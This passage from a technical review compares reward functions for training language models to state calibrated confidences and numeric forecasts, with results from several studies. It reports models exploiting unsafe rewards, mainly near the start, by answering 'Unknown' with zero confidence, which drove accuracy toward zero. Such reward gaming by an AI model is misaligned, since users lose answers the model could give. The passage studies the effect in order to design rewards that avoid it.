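Doubling the Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, since giving up earns more reward than answering only when the model's best answer is likely to be wrong. The log score, which makes giving up the better choice over a wider range, reduced accuracy more. By the end of training, some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

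The damage varied a lot between datasets. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, although the correctness-trained model solved about half of the easy problems. The model should still have answered the problems it was fairly sure about, so the incentive alone doesn't explain why accuracy fell so far. One likely reason is that once every rollout is "Unknown" with zero confidence, all the rewards in a group are equal and training has no better answer to reinforce. On BigMath, another mathematics set, doubling the Brier term had almost no effect. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model finds the exploit.

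A developer who wants to use the log score can keep a wrong answer from earning more than a right one by scaling the score down enough and setting a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues multiplied the score by $1/\log 202$, or about 0.19, so that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at any confidence above 1 in 203. Accuracy in their experiments stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

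### Averaging over users' thresholds

Wu and colleagues reached the RLCR reward from a different starting point. They wanted a model that answers when its chance of being right is above a threshold the user chooses, and abstains otherwise. They first put the threshold and the penalty in the prompt, drew a new threshold for each training question, and applied the scoring of Kalai and colleagues. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was, and it refused too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

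They then had the model state a confidence $q$ and left the decision to a simple rule, which gives the answer only if $q$ is at least $t$. To keep the penalties finite, they rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for abstaining, which leaves the best decision unchanged. If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is

$$2cq-q^2 = c-(q-c)^2$$

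where $c$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward, so the Brier term amounts to an assumption that all thresholds matter equally. Putting more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 gives a version of the log score with a floor. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that meets their three conditions is an average of this kind, with some choice of weights, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

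Wu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. With the evenly weighted reward, it solved 39.5% of them, compared with 36.1% after correctness-only training, and the Brier score of its confidences improved from 0.518 to 0.161. The improvement carried over only partly to SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where the model was right 6% of the time. Its calibration error there fell from 0.82 before training to a still very high 0.46.

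### Choosing the direction of error

All strictly safe rewards make the honest confidence the best report, but a model that hasn't finished learning will miss it, and the rewards differ in how much expected reward it then loses. Tan and colleagues use this difference to arrange the rewards on a spectrum. The reward at the underconfident end gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one. They call it the Brier-log hybrid because it resembles half the RLCR reward at low confidence and the log score near certainty. A family of rewards with an adjustable constant lies toward the other end. The table compares the expected reward lost by misstating a 70% chance, with the constant set to 4.

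| Reward | Stating 50% | Stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

Under the hybrid, exaggerating by 20 points costs almost three times as much as understating by 20 points. Under Overconfidence-4, exaggerating is slightly cheaper.

Results from three small models and several datasets mostly followed this order. Training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, and overconfidence generally decreased along the spectrum. On BigMath, the models trained with RLCR's reward or the hybrid were well calibrated. The main exception was a model whose many badly formatted answers distorted its measured accuracy.

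On DeepMath, the hybrid solved 33% of the easy problems, compared with 51% for correctness plus Brier (RLCR) and 53% for correctness alone. Tan and colleagues proved that better answers earn more reward under the hybrid, but that doesn't rule out lower accuracy, and the difference in reward is small at low confidence. At a confidence of 10%, a right answer earns 0.2 more than a wrong one under RLCR and only 0.105 more under the hybrid. This weak incentive on hard problems is a plausible reason for the lower accuracy, though formatting or unstable training could also have contributed.

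### Hard questions and the temptation to say "Unknown"

On many forecasting questions, even the best answer is probably wrong, so the size of the incentive at low confidence matters. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, when they trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters. One language model turned about 248,000 news articles into open questions with short answers, such as the one about Ukraine's prime minister. Another discarded unclear questions and removed hints, leaving about 52,000 questions. During training, a third model judged whether each answer matched the outcome.

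They compared three rewards on 207 validation questions. Rewarding correctness alone made the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by stating zero confidence every time. The second reward, which they call the "Brier score", is the RLCR reward and already includes a term for correctness. It improved calibration and accuracy, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Their own reward adds correctness a second time. This cut "Unknown" answers to about 4% and raised accuracy, while the calibration-sensitive score stayed the same.

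The result seems to contradict the proof that better answers always pay under RLCR. But a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only $0.05^2=0.0025$ on average, and only if the model states the right confidence. In general, for an answer with chance $p$ and a stated confidence $q$, the expected reward is

$$2pq-q^2=q\,(2p-q)$$

The average reward is negative whenever the model states a confidence more than twice its true chance of being right. A model that states 20% confidence in guesses that are right 5% of the time loses 0.02 per guess on average, so it would do better to answer "Unknown". Models usually start out overconfident, so early training can teach them to stop guessing before they learn to state low confidences. Once they stop, they rarely sample guesses that might have been right.

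Adding correctness to the reward again raises the expected reward by $p$. The overconfident 5% guess then earns $0.05-0.02=0.03$, so it beats "Unknown" even before the model is calibrated. The best confidence stays the same because the extra term doesn't depend on confidence. Chandak and colleagues attribute the benefit to better exploration, since a right answer to a hard question now earns a large reward even if the model had little confidence in it.

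The finished model had a better Brier score on 302 later questions than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model without forecasting training, although several larger models were more accurate. Chandak and colleagues also trained it on 2,000 yes/no questions, leaving out the extra correctness term for those questions. Training on open questions alone had not improved its yes/no forecasts.

### Training confidence separately

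The incentive to give up exists because the same reward shapes both the answer and the confidence. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, avoid it by holding the answer fixed. The model answers first. It then states a confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step, and training updates only that step. Since the answer is already part of the input, the model can't raise its reward by answering badly, and even the log score is safe. (They clip it to avoid infinite penalties.)

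On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this reduced the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its ranking score from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%. With separate training, the developer also doesn't have to balance correctness against calibration, and the method works on a model whose answers are already good enough.

A second network can estimate the confidence instead. Wu and colleagues trained a model with PPO, which also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. They used the correctness reward, so the expected reward was the chance of being right. On the competition problems, the critic's estimates had a Brier score of 0.141, better than the 0.161 of the model trained to state its confidence.

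Damani and colleagues argue for joint training, and compared RLCR with two alternatives on HotpotQA. For one, they applied the Brier reward to the correctness-trained model's analysis and confidence only. For the other, they trained a second model of the same size to judge the first model's answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
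| RLCR | 62.1% | **0.03** | **0.69** | **0.21** |
| Confidence trained afterwards | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Second model as judge | **63.0%** | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may reinforce each other. But they also suspect that training only for correctness leaves a model poorly prepared to learn confidence, which would make the comparison unfair to separate training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues got much better ranking from an ordinary assistant model, which fits the second explanation, although they used different questions.

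Joint training didn't do better everywhere either. On mathematics, the second model ranked answers better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67), but on other subjects it ranked them worse (0.55 against 0.60). The critic in Wu and colleagues' experiment followed the same pattern, with a calibration error of 0.67 on SimpleQA against 0.46 for stated confidence. So did a small classifier that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on their model's internal activity. It was slightly better calibrated than the model's stated confidence on TriviaQA, but on medical exam questions its error was 0.21 against 0.11. In all three cases, the confidence the model had learned to state carried over better to new subjects, whether or not the model had learned to answer at the same time.

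## Five honest rewards, five different forecasters

Every strictly proper score has the same best report, the forecaster's actual belief, but two such scores can still rank the same forecasters differently. Researchers comparing human forecasters long treated these scores as interchangeable. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, quote a 1970 remark by Staël von Holstein that different rules lead to "essentially the same rankings". They checked this on ten people who had all answered the same 21 questions about world events. The correlation between the Brier ranking and the log ranking was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One person fell from third place to last because some of their very confident forecasts were wrong. Ten people with similar scores can change places easily, so this is weak evidence about how much rankings usually move.

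In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of score matters in training. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b five times on the same yes/no questions and changed only the reward. The five rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two scores from the less familiar beta family.

### Where each score puts its weight

In the storm example, people pay for protection against a \$1 loss if the forecast is above their price, here $t$ dollars. If the storm comes, everyone whose price was above the forecast went unprotected and lost $1-t$ more than necessary. If it doesn't come, everyone whose price was below the forecast wasted $t$. Let $w(t)$ describe how many people face each price. The total losses from a forecast $r$ are then

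$$\ell_1(r)=\int_r^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell_0(r)=\int_0^r t\,w(t)\,dt$$

with and without a storm. Any $w$ that is positive everywhere gives a strictly proper score, as long as the losses are finite.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, proposed weight functions with two adjustable numbers:

$$w(t) \propto t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$$

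With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the weight is uniform and the loss is the Brier score, apart from a constant factor. As $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both approach zero, the loss approaches the log score, which puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%. As they grow together, the weight concentrates at 50%, until all that matters about a forecast is which side of 50% it falls on. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) repeats the proof that the score is strictly proper for all positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and treats them as a way to choose which errors to penalize most.

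Beta(2,8) centres its weight on 20%. The penalty is 0.8 for a confident "no" that turns out wrong and 0.2 for a confident "yes" that turns out wrong, which suits a user for whom a missed event is four times as bad as a false alarm. Beta(2,8) reflects this preference while keeping the best report equal to the actual probability, whereas squared error with a fourfold weight on events that happen pushes the best report above it.

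Beta(8,8) has its weight centred on 50%. The table shows the expected extra loss from exaggerating a forecast by ten percentage points at each of three probabilities. Each score has its own scale, so only losses in the same row are comparable.

| Reward | Reporting 20% for a 10% chance | Reporting 55% for a 45% chance | Reporting 90% for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.044 |
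| Brier | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Spherical | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.017 | 0.001 | below 0.0001 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 0.0001 |

The Beta(8,8) score is strictly proper, but it gives reports of 10% and 20% almost the same score. Merkle and Steyvers call a similar but more extreme score "practically non-strict".

### Same optimum, different updates

For any score built from a weight function, the slope of the expected loss at a report $r$, when the true chance is $p$, is

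$$(r-p)\,w(r)$$

The first factor is the error, which is the same for every score and is zero only at the honest report. The second factor, $w(r)$, determines how strongly training corrects that error. If a model could correct every error completely, $w(r)$ would not affect its final reports. But training adjusts the same parameters for every question and stops after a limited number of steps, so the questions with the largest $w(r)$ have the most influence on what the model learns.

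When training compares rollouts within a group, this difference directly affects the update. Suppose two rollouts report 5% and 15% for an event that then doesn't happen. The 5% report earns 0.02 more under the Brier reward, but only 0.00008 more under Beta(8,8). Under Beta(8,8), both advantages are therefore almost zero, and the model learns almost nothing from the question. If the rollouts report 45% and 55% instead, the lower report earns 0.10 more under the Brier reward and 0.15 more under Beta(8,8).

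Buja and colleagues expected the choice of weights to matter most for rigid models, such as straight lines, which can't fit every region at once. Flexible models should gain less from it. That supports interchangeability, since large language models are among the most flexible models. But flexibility only helps if training lasts long enough to use it. Each of these runs had only 200 steps with a batch size of 32, so the model saw at most 6,400 of the 7,076 training questions.

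### What the five models did

The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026 and were about events 7 to 90 days ahead. Turtel and colleagues kept the starting model, data, learning rate and number of rollouts the same for all five rewards. They then sampled and scored five forecasts from each model for each of 965 test questions. "Ranking" is the chance that an event that happened gets a higher forecast than one that didn't. Length is in tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates.

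| Reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | **−0.513** | 0.1653 | **0.0434** | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | **0.1648** | 0.0568 | **0.751** | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
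| None (untrained) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | 663 |

A forecaster that always answered 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have a Brier score of 0.204. All five rewards improved on the untrained model, though the 95% confidence interval for the improvement from Beta(8,8) ran from 0.001 to 0.026. The calibration of the model trained with Beta(8,8) also stayed close to the untrained model's, as expected, because that reward barely corrects errors at low probabilities and most of the events don't happen.

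Training on a score did not always produce the best model on that score. Only the log and Brier models came first on their own scores. The spherical and Beta(2,8) models each came third on theirs, and the Beta(8,8) model came last of the five on its own. The Beta(8,8) model probably did badly because so many groups of rollouts had almost equal rewards that it learned from fewer questions.

### Bias, information and noise

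Two models can have nearly the same Brier score but make different kinds of mistakes. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting errors into three kinds and illustrates them with a game where forecasters predict whether two fair coin tosses will both be heads.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%, for an expected Brier score of 0.1875. One who learns the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, which lowers the score to 0.125. If that forecaster wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the forecasts become 0% and 60%. They are now too high on average, which is bias, and the score rises to 0.13. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. This forecaster also says 0% or 50%, and the average is the correct 25%, but the variation is noise because it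 is unrelated to the outcome. The expected score is 0.25, which is worse than the uninformed forecaster's 0.1875.

Real forecasts don't come with labels for what the forecaster heard, so the method fits a statistical model to many questions at once. It assumes that an event happens if the sum $Z^*$ of all relevant signals is positive, and that the forecaster acts on a sum $Z$ of the signals they picked up, relevant or not. Both sums follow normal distributions, and $Z^*$ has a variance of 1. Then

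- bias is $\mathbb{E}[Z]-\mathbb{E}[Z^*]$,
- information is $\gamma=\text{Cov}(Z,Z^*)$,
- noise is $\text{Var}(Z)-\text{Cov}(Z,Z^*)$.

The forecaster reports $\Phi\big(Z/\sqrt{1-\gamma}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This would be the right probability if $Z$ had no bias or noise, and the method assumes that the forecaster is unaware of either. The method divides an improvement in the Brier score among the three by changing them one at a time and averaging the results over all six possible orders.

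The table gives each component's contribution to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the component got worse.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | **2.6** |
| Brier | 5.8 | **3.7** | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | **6.6** | 1.9 | 0.4 |
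| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | **3.7** | −1.6 |

Lower bias accounts for most of the improvement under every reward except Beta(8,8), where it contributes about as much as information. The trained models gave many more low probabilities than the untrained one, which suggests that the untrained model's probabilities were too high overall. By contrast, when Satopää and colleagues applied the method to a four-year tournament of human forecasters, they found that training people, putting them in teams and grouping the best together helped mainly by reducing noise.

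The log and Brier models reached almost the same Brier score in different ways. The log model became less noisy, while the Brier model's forecasts became more closely related to the outcomes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. The log score's expected loss has greater curvature at every probability, $1/(p(1-p))$ compared with 2 for the Brier score, so it rewards a forecaster more for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If learning takes the same effort under both scores, the log-trained forecaster should end up with more information.

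That argument depends on the scale of the rewards. Tripling the Brier reward leaves its best report unchanged but makes it the more sharply curved of the two between about 21% and 79%. The prediction then no longer follows. Turtel and colleagues used one learning rate for all five rewards without tuning it for each, so their experiment compares each score at a particular scale. A different learning rate might have changed the results.

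### One forecast or several

If the user can ask for several forecasts and average them, it matters whether the errors are noise or a shared bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. It can't remove a bias that all the forecasts share. It can also add a distortion, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so noise around an extreme forecast mostly pushes the average toward 50%.

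A model with less noise should therefore gain less from repeated sampling. Turtel and colleagues took the median of the five forecasts for each question, which improved the log model's Brier score by 0.0026, the least of any model. The Brier model improved by 0.0038, the most of the five trained models, and the untrained model improved by 0.0073. The differences among the trained models are small, but the log model's small gain is consistent with its lower noise. Someone who acts on a single forecast may prefer the log-trained model for its consistency, but that advantage over the Brier-trained model matters less to someone who can run several forecasts.

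Sampling one model repeatedly has limits, because rollouts that misread an article in the same way produce similar errors. Turtel and colleagues suggest combining models trained on different rewards, because those models' errors may differ more, but they haven't tested this.

### How much could be chance

Most of these comparisons depend on one training run per reward, and training involves a lot of random sampling. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds per reward. The table gives the averages, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

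| | Log reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | **0.1651** (0.1638 to 0.1670) | 0.1662 (0.1635 to 0.1682) |
| Calibration error | **0.043** (0.031 to 0.063) | 0.066 (0.059 to 0.073) |
| Log score | **−0.513** (−0.518 to −0.510) | −0.524 (−0.527 to −0.520) |
| Ranking | 0.740 (0.735 to 0.743) | 0.740 (0.733 to 0.752) |

The Brier model's narrow lead in Brier score reversed, and its lead in ranking disappeared. The three Brier runs alone scored from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a range that includes the original scores of the log, Brier, spherical and Beta(2,8) models, so the order of those four is uninformative. The order also depends on the sampled answers. With a single answer per question, Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score, log score and calibration. Only the Beta(8,8) model scored outside that range, and its calibration error was well above that of any repeated run, though Turtel and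 colleagues trained it only once.

The log reward's advantage on the log score is more convincing, because all three log runs beat all three Brier runs. If the rewards made no difference, that would happen one time in 20.

Across the three seeds, Brier training again gave more information than log training, while log training gave less noise and less bias. Each difference had an estimated probability above 99.9%. That figure probably overstates the certainty about the rewards themselves, because the statistical model gives all the runs in a group the same bias, information and noise, and so doesn't account for how much another training run might differ.

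Answer length could also explain the information gains. The Brier and Beta(8,8) models wrote the longest answers and had the largest gains. Longer reasoning may have helped them use the evidence, regardless of why their answers were longer. An experiment that held length fixed would show whether the reward's shape has a separate effect.

Clipping probably matters less. Turtel and colleagues clipped all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the log reward they tested penalized extreme errors less than the pure log score does. A harsher version might have separated the models further or made training less stable.

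Tan and colleagues' experiments, in which a model answers questions and states its confidence, support the view that the shape of a proper reward affects the result. One of their rewards, Overconfidence-1000, is strictly proper but almost flat, so it nearly amounts to rewarding correctness alone. A model trained on it was only slightly less overconfident than one trained on correctness alone. As with Beta(8,8), the honest report was best, but the reward for moving toward it was too weak to have much effect.

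The choice between the log and Brier rewards affects the Brier score less than the number of answers the user samples. The two rewards' average Brier scores over three seeds differ by 0.0011, while taking the median of five forecasts improved every model's score by at least 0.0026.

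## Numeric forecasts: from blurred averages to trained distributions

A forecaster trained on squared error should report 6.2 months for the delayed product, although the product never ships at 6.2 months. This mistake is easy to miss in a table, but it is visible when a neural network predicts a picture, because an average of several possible pictures is a blur.

### Blurred video and smooth weather maps

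In *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015), Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun trained networks to predict the next frames of a video from the previous ones. Those trained with squared error produced blurry frames. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. Expected squared error is lowest when each pixel is set to its mean over the two outcomes, so the best prediction shows a half-transparent ball in both places.

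Absolute error reduced the blur but didn't remove it. Predicting each pixel's median minimizes this error, but it can make an object disappear when its position is uncertain. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of three places, each pixel is more likely to show background than ball, so the frame with the lowest expected error has no ball. Mathieu and colleagues got sharper frames partly by training a second network to distinguish predicted frames from real ones and rewarding predictions that it classified as real.

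Weather models that learn from past data had the same problem. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained to minimise squared error, and its maps became smoother the further ahead it forecast. If a storm will hit one of two coasts, the map with the lowest expected squared error shows a weak storm on both, which is little help to anyone who needs to know how strong the wind could get.

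Developers then trained models to produce a set of different maps. Each model takes random numbers as an extra input, so each run gives a different map, and the CRPS compares the whole set with the weather that followed. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a model of this kind into operation in July 2025. Google's WeatherNext 2, released that November, was also trained on the CRPS. Other methods can also prevent blurring. Google's earlier GenCast starts each map from random noise and removes the noise step by step.

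### Why scoring each sample alone removes the spread

A language model's samples also form a distribution, and a pointwise reward, which scores each sample alone, destroys it. Let $X$ be the sampled report and $Y$ the outcome. Since the two are independent given the evidence,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-Y)^2\right] = \big(\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y)$$

A model that samples its forecast from the correct distribution for the delayed product has the right mean, but the forecast and the outcome each have a variance of 65.16, so its expected squared error is 130.3. If the model always forecasts 6.2 months, only the outcome varies, and the expected squared error is 65.2. Other pointwise losses also favour a single answer, though a different one.

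| Loss | Sampling from the belief | Best single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 130.3 | 65.2, at 6.2 months |
| Absolute error | 6.12 | 3.80, at 4 months |
| Exact match | 0.70 | 0.60, at 2 months |

This holds for every pointwise reward. A model that picks at random among several answers earns the average of their expected rewards, which can't be higher than the best answer's.

Ordinary supervised training avoids the problem because it raises the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct number. This amounts to scoring the model's sampling distribution with the log score, which is strictly proper, so the expected score is best only when that distribution matches the model's belief.

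### Dividing by the spread can replace the mean with the median

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which made yes/no forecasts overconfident, also affects numeric ones. Suppose two rollouts on the shipping question report 6 and 6.4 months. Both are 0.2 months from the mean, so they have the same expected squared error, and without the division neither has an advantage on average. With the division, the rollout closer to the outcome always gets +1 and the other gets −1, no matter how much closer it is. The report of 6 months is closer in nine cases out of ten, so its average advantage is +0.8.

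If all the rollouts are close to some number $r$, the differences between their squared-error rewards are roughly proportional to $y-r$, where $y$ is the outcome. Standard GRPO divides these differences by the rewards' standard deviation, which is proportional to $|y-r|$, so only the sign of $y-r$ remains. The average update then pushes the reports up if the outcome is more likely to be above $r$ than below it, and down if it is less likely, which moves them toward the median. A model trained this way on squared error may end up near the median of 4 months instead of the mean of 6.2. This follows from the algebra but still needs an experimental test.

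### Absolute error in practice

*From Critic to Confidence* (Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues, 2026) compared three pointwise rewards using PPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of a group's rewards. The models estimated the grams of carbohydrate in a described meal and the price of an appliance in dollars. The first reward was the negative absolute error. The second was a bell curve around the true value, which gave almost no credit for errors much larger than a tolerance of 10. The third gave 1 point for any answer within 7.5 grams or 5 dollars of the true value and 0 otherwise.

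Each of these rewards is maximized by reporting a different quantity. Under the bell-curve reward with a tolerance of 10 months, the best report for the delayed product is about 3.6 months, because the 30-month outcome has almost no influence. The table gives the mean absolute errors for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Carbohydrates, 4B | Carbohydrates, 8B | Price, 4B | Price, 8B |
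|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | **10.2** | **9.5** | **12.5** | **11.6** |
| Absolute-error reward | 11.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| Bell-curve reward | 11.5 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Hit-or-miss reward | 14.6 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Since the test used absolute error, the absolute-error reward should in theory do best of the three, and it did in three of the four columns. Supervised training did even better on this test. But when the meal descriptions were in other languages, its errors were 30.0 and 25.0 grams, compared with 23.5 and 20.6 grams for the absolute-error reward.

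A model trained this way can still give some information about its uncertainty. PPO's critic, which estimates the reward, here learns to predict the size of the error. For the delayed product, an ideal critic would predict 3.8 months, the expected absolute error at the median. Dhaliwal and colleagues found that the critic identified unreliable answers better than the model's stated confidence or its output token probabilities did. But a single expected error doesn't distinguish the risk of a long delay from the risk of an early release.

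The reward also had a side effect. Absolute error has no upper limit, so Dhaliwal and colleagues assigned a reward of −500 to answers without a readable number. They later sent the 4-billion-parameter model 500 requests unrelated to food, and it gave a carbohydrate estimate for 29% of them, compared with 8% for the model trained on the bell curve. They suspect the large penalty taught the model to always produce a number.

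### Scoring a group of samples

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, use the CRPS to score all of a model's samples for a question together. They call their method Distribution-Aware Reward, or DAR. If the samples are $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and the true value is $y$, the group's score is

$$R = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|p_k-y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}|p_k-p_l|$$

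This is the sample form of the CRPS with its sign reversed, so the second term rewards spread.

A weather model can learn directly from this score, because calculus shows how each number in its output should change. A language model that samples text needs a separate reward for each rollout, because a shared one cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. DAR therefore removes one sample at a time, recomputes the score and credits the sample with the difference:

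$$R_k = R - R_{-k}$$

where $R_{-k}$ is the score of the group without sample $k$. Park and colleagues illustrate this with samples of 3, 4 and 8 for a true value of 5. The score of the full group is −0.89.

| Sample | Squared-error reward | Group score without the sample | DAR credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | −1.00 | +0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.25 | +0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.25 | +0.36 |

The sample of 8 is furthest from the true value of 5, so squared error gives it the worst reward. But it is also the only sample above 5, and without it every sample would be too low. DAR gives it as much credit as the sample of 4. The sample of 3 gets little credit because 4 is on the same side and closer. Once the average reward is subtracted, the squared-error reward makes 3 more likely and 8 less likely, while DAR does the opposite.

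When GRPO subtracts the average credit, the full group's score $R$ cancels, leaving each sample with the average of all the leave-one-out scores minus its own. On average, this update improves the CRPS of groups with $K-1$ samples, so the only drawback of the subtraction is a slightly smaller group.

### Small groups make the distribution too narrow

Park and colleagues point out that the score underestimates the spread by a factor of $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the group size, because its double sum includes each sample's distance from itself, which is always zero. The underestimate is larger for smaller groups and can remove the tail of a distribution completely, although they describe the effect as slightly conservative.

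Let $G(y)$ be the believed probability that the outcome is at or below $y$. If the training improves the average score of groups of $n$ samples, the best sampling distribution has

$$F(y) = \frac12 + \frac{n}{n-1}\left(G(y)-\frac12\right)$$

with values below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. Every cumulative probability moves away from one half, which draws the samples toward the median. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues used 12 rollouts, so $n$ is 11 after the subtraction. With four rollouts, $n$ would be 3.

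| Months | Belief | Best samples, 12 rollouts | Best samples, 4 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 35% |
| 4 | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| 6 | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| 30 | 10% | 6% | 0% |

With four rollouts, the best-scoring model never produces the 30-month disaster. Replacing $2K^2$ with $2K(K-1)$ in the score fixes this, because the average then covers only pairs of different samples. Statisticians call this version the fair CRPS, and the European Centre's researchers trained their weather model on a close variant of it.

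Park and colleagues also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the credits, which lets the same settings work for milliseconds and for bytes. But that standard deviation depends on the outcome, so the division gives some outcomes more weight than others. The distributions in the table are therefore only approximate targets for the training they ran.

### What the group reward changed

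Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. The model predicted a program's running time or memory use from its code, or a property of a molecule from its chemical formula written as text. At test time, Park and colleagues averaged 32 samples per question to get each prediction. In the table, rank correlation measures how well the predictions order the cases, where 1 is a perfect order. The molecule rows give the root mean squared error.

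| Measure | Supervised | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage error of 90% intervals | 0.15 | 0.42 | **0.03** |
| Running time, rank correlation | 0.61 | 0.60 | **0.66** |
| Memory use, rank correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 | **0.96** |
| Solubility, error | 0.881 | 0.878 | **0.871** |
| Hydration energy, error | 2.755 | 2.561 | **2.360** |
| Lipophilicity, error | 0.820 | 0.822 | **0.776** |

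The coverage error is the gap between 90% and the share of true values that fell inside the 90% intervals, averaged over the five datasets. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 percentage points, so an average error of 0.42 means the squared-error model's intervals usually missed far too many true values. This is the loss of spread that the theory predicts. On memory use, the standard deviation of the squared-error model's samples was 0.002 bytes, compared with 2,070 bytes after supervised training. But on solubility, the squared-error model's samples were almost as spread out as the supervised model's.

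The 0.03 comes from coverage that Park and colleagues measured after recalibrating the variance of every method's predictions. Before that step, DAR's samples were still much too narrow. A calibrated forecaster's errors should be about as large as its stated uncertainty, but on lipophilicity DAR's typical error was 0.776, about six times its samples' standard deviation of 0.128. On memory use, the average error was about 29,100 bytes and the standard deviation was 303 bytes. DAR therefore seems to have learned which questions were harder, but not how large its errors would be.

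One likely reason is that the model trained on the same questions repeatedly. Training on running time or memory use could last for 300 steps of 256 questions, or about 13 passes over 6,000 training examples. If a model has learned the answers to its training questions, the CRPS rewards it for being certain about them, and it may become equally certain about new ones. Training on each forecasting question only once, as the 2025 Polymarket study did, would reduce this risk.

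DAR had the best CRPS on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, running time, supervised training did better, with a CRPS of 0.307 against DAR's 0.339 (lower is better). Park and colleagues attribute this to a few difficult cases and show that the order reverses when they exclude the worst 2%. But a distribution is most useful in those cases, so this is still a weakness of DAR for anyone who cares about rare, slow programs.

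Rewarding spread makes the average prediction more accurate, and Park and colleagues suggest this is because errors cancel when some samples are too high and others too low. On running time, DAR raised the share of questions with samples on both sides of the true value from 37.7% to 53.6%. Just adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward gave much of DAR's improvement on hydration energy, reducing the error from 2.561 to 2.388, but it didn't help on running time.

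Replacing the CRPS with a log score in the leave-one-out credit gave a rank correlation of 0.63 on running time and an error of 2.368 on hydration energy. These are close to DAR's results, so scoring the samples as a group may matter more than the choice of proper score.

### Quantile and CRPS losses on a separate output

Another approach attaches a small network, called a value head, that turns the language model's internal activity into numbers. Supervised training can then use any of the losses directly, without sampling. Park and colleagues trained value heads with quantile loss and with the CRPS of a normal distribution. On running time and lipophilicity, both did worse than reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward.

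| Method | Running time, rank correlation | Lipophilicity, error |
|---|---|---|
| Value head, squared error | 0.23 | 0.946 |
| Value head, quantile loss | 0.58 | 0.920 |
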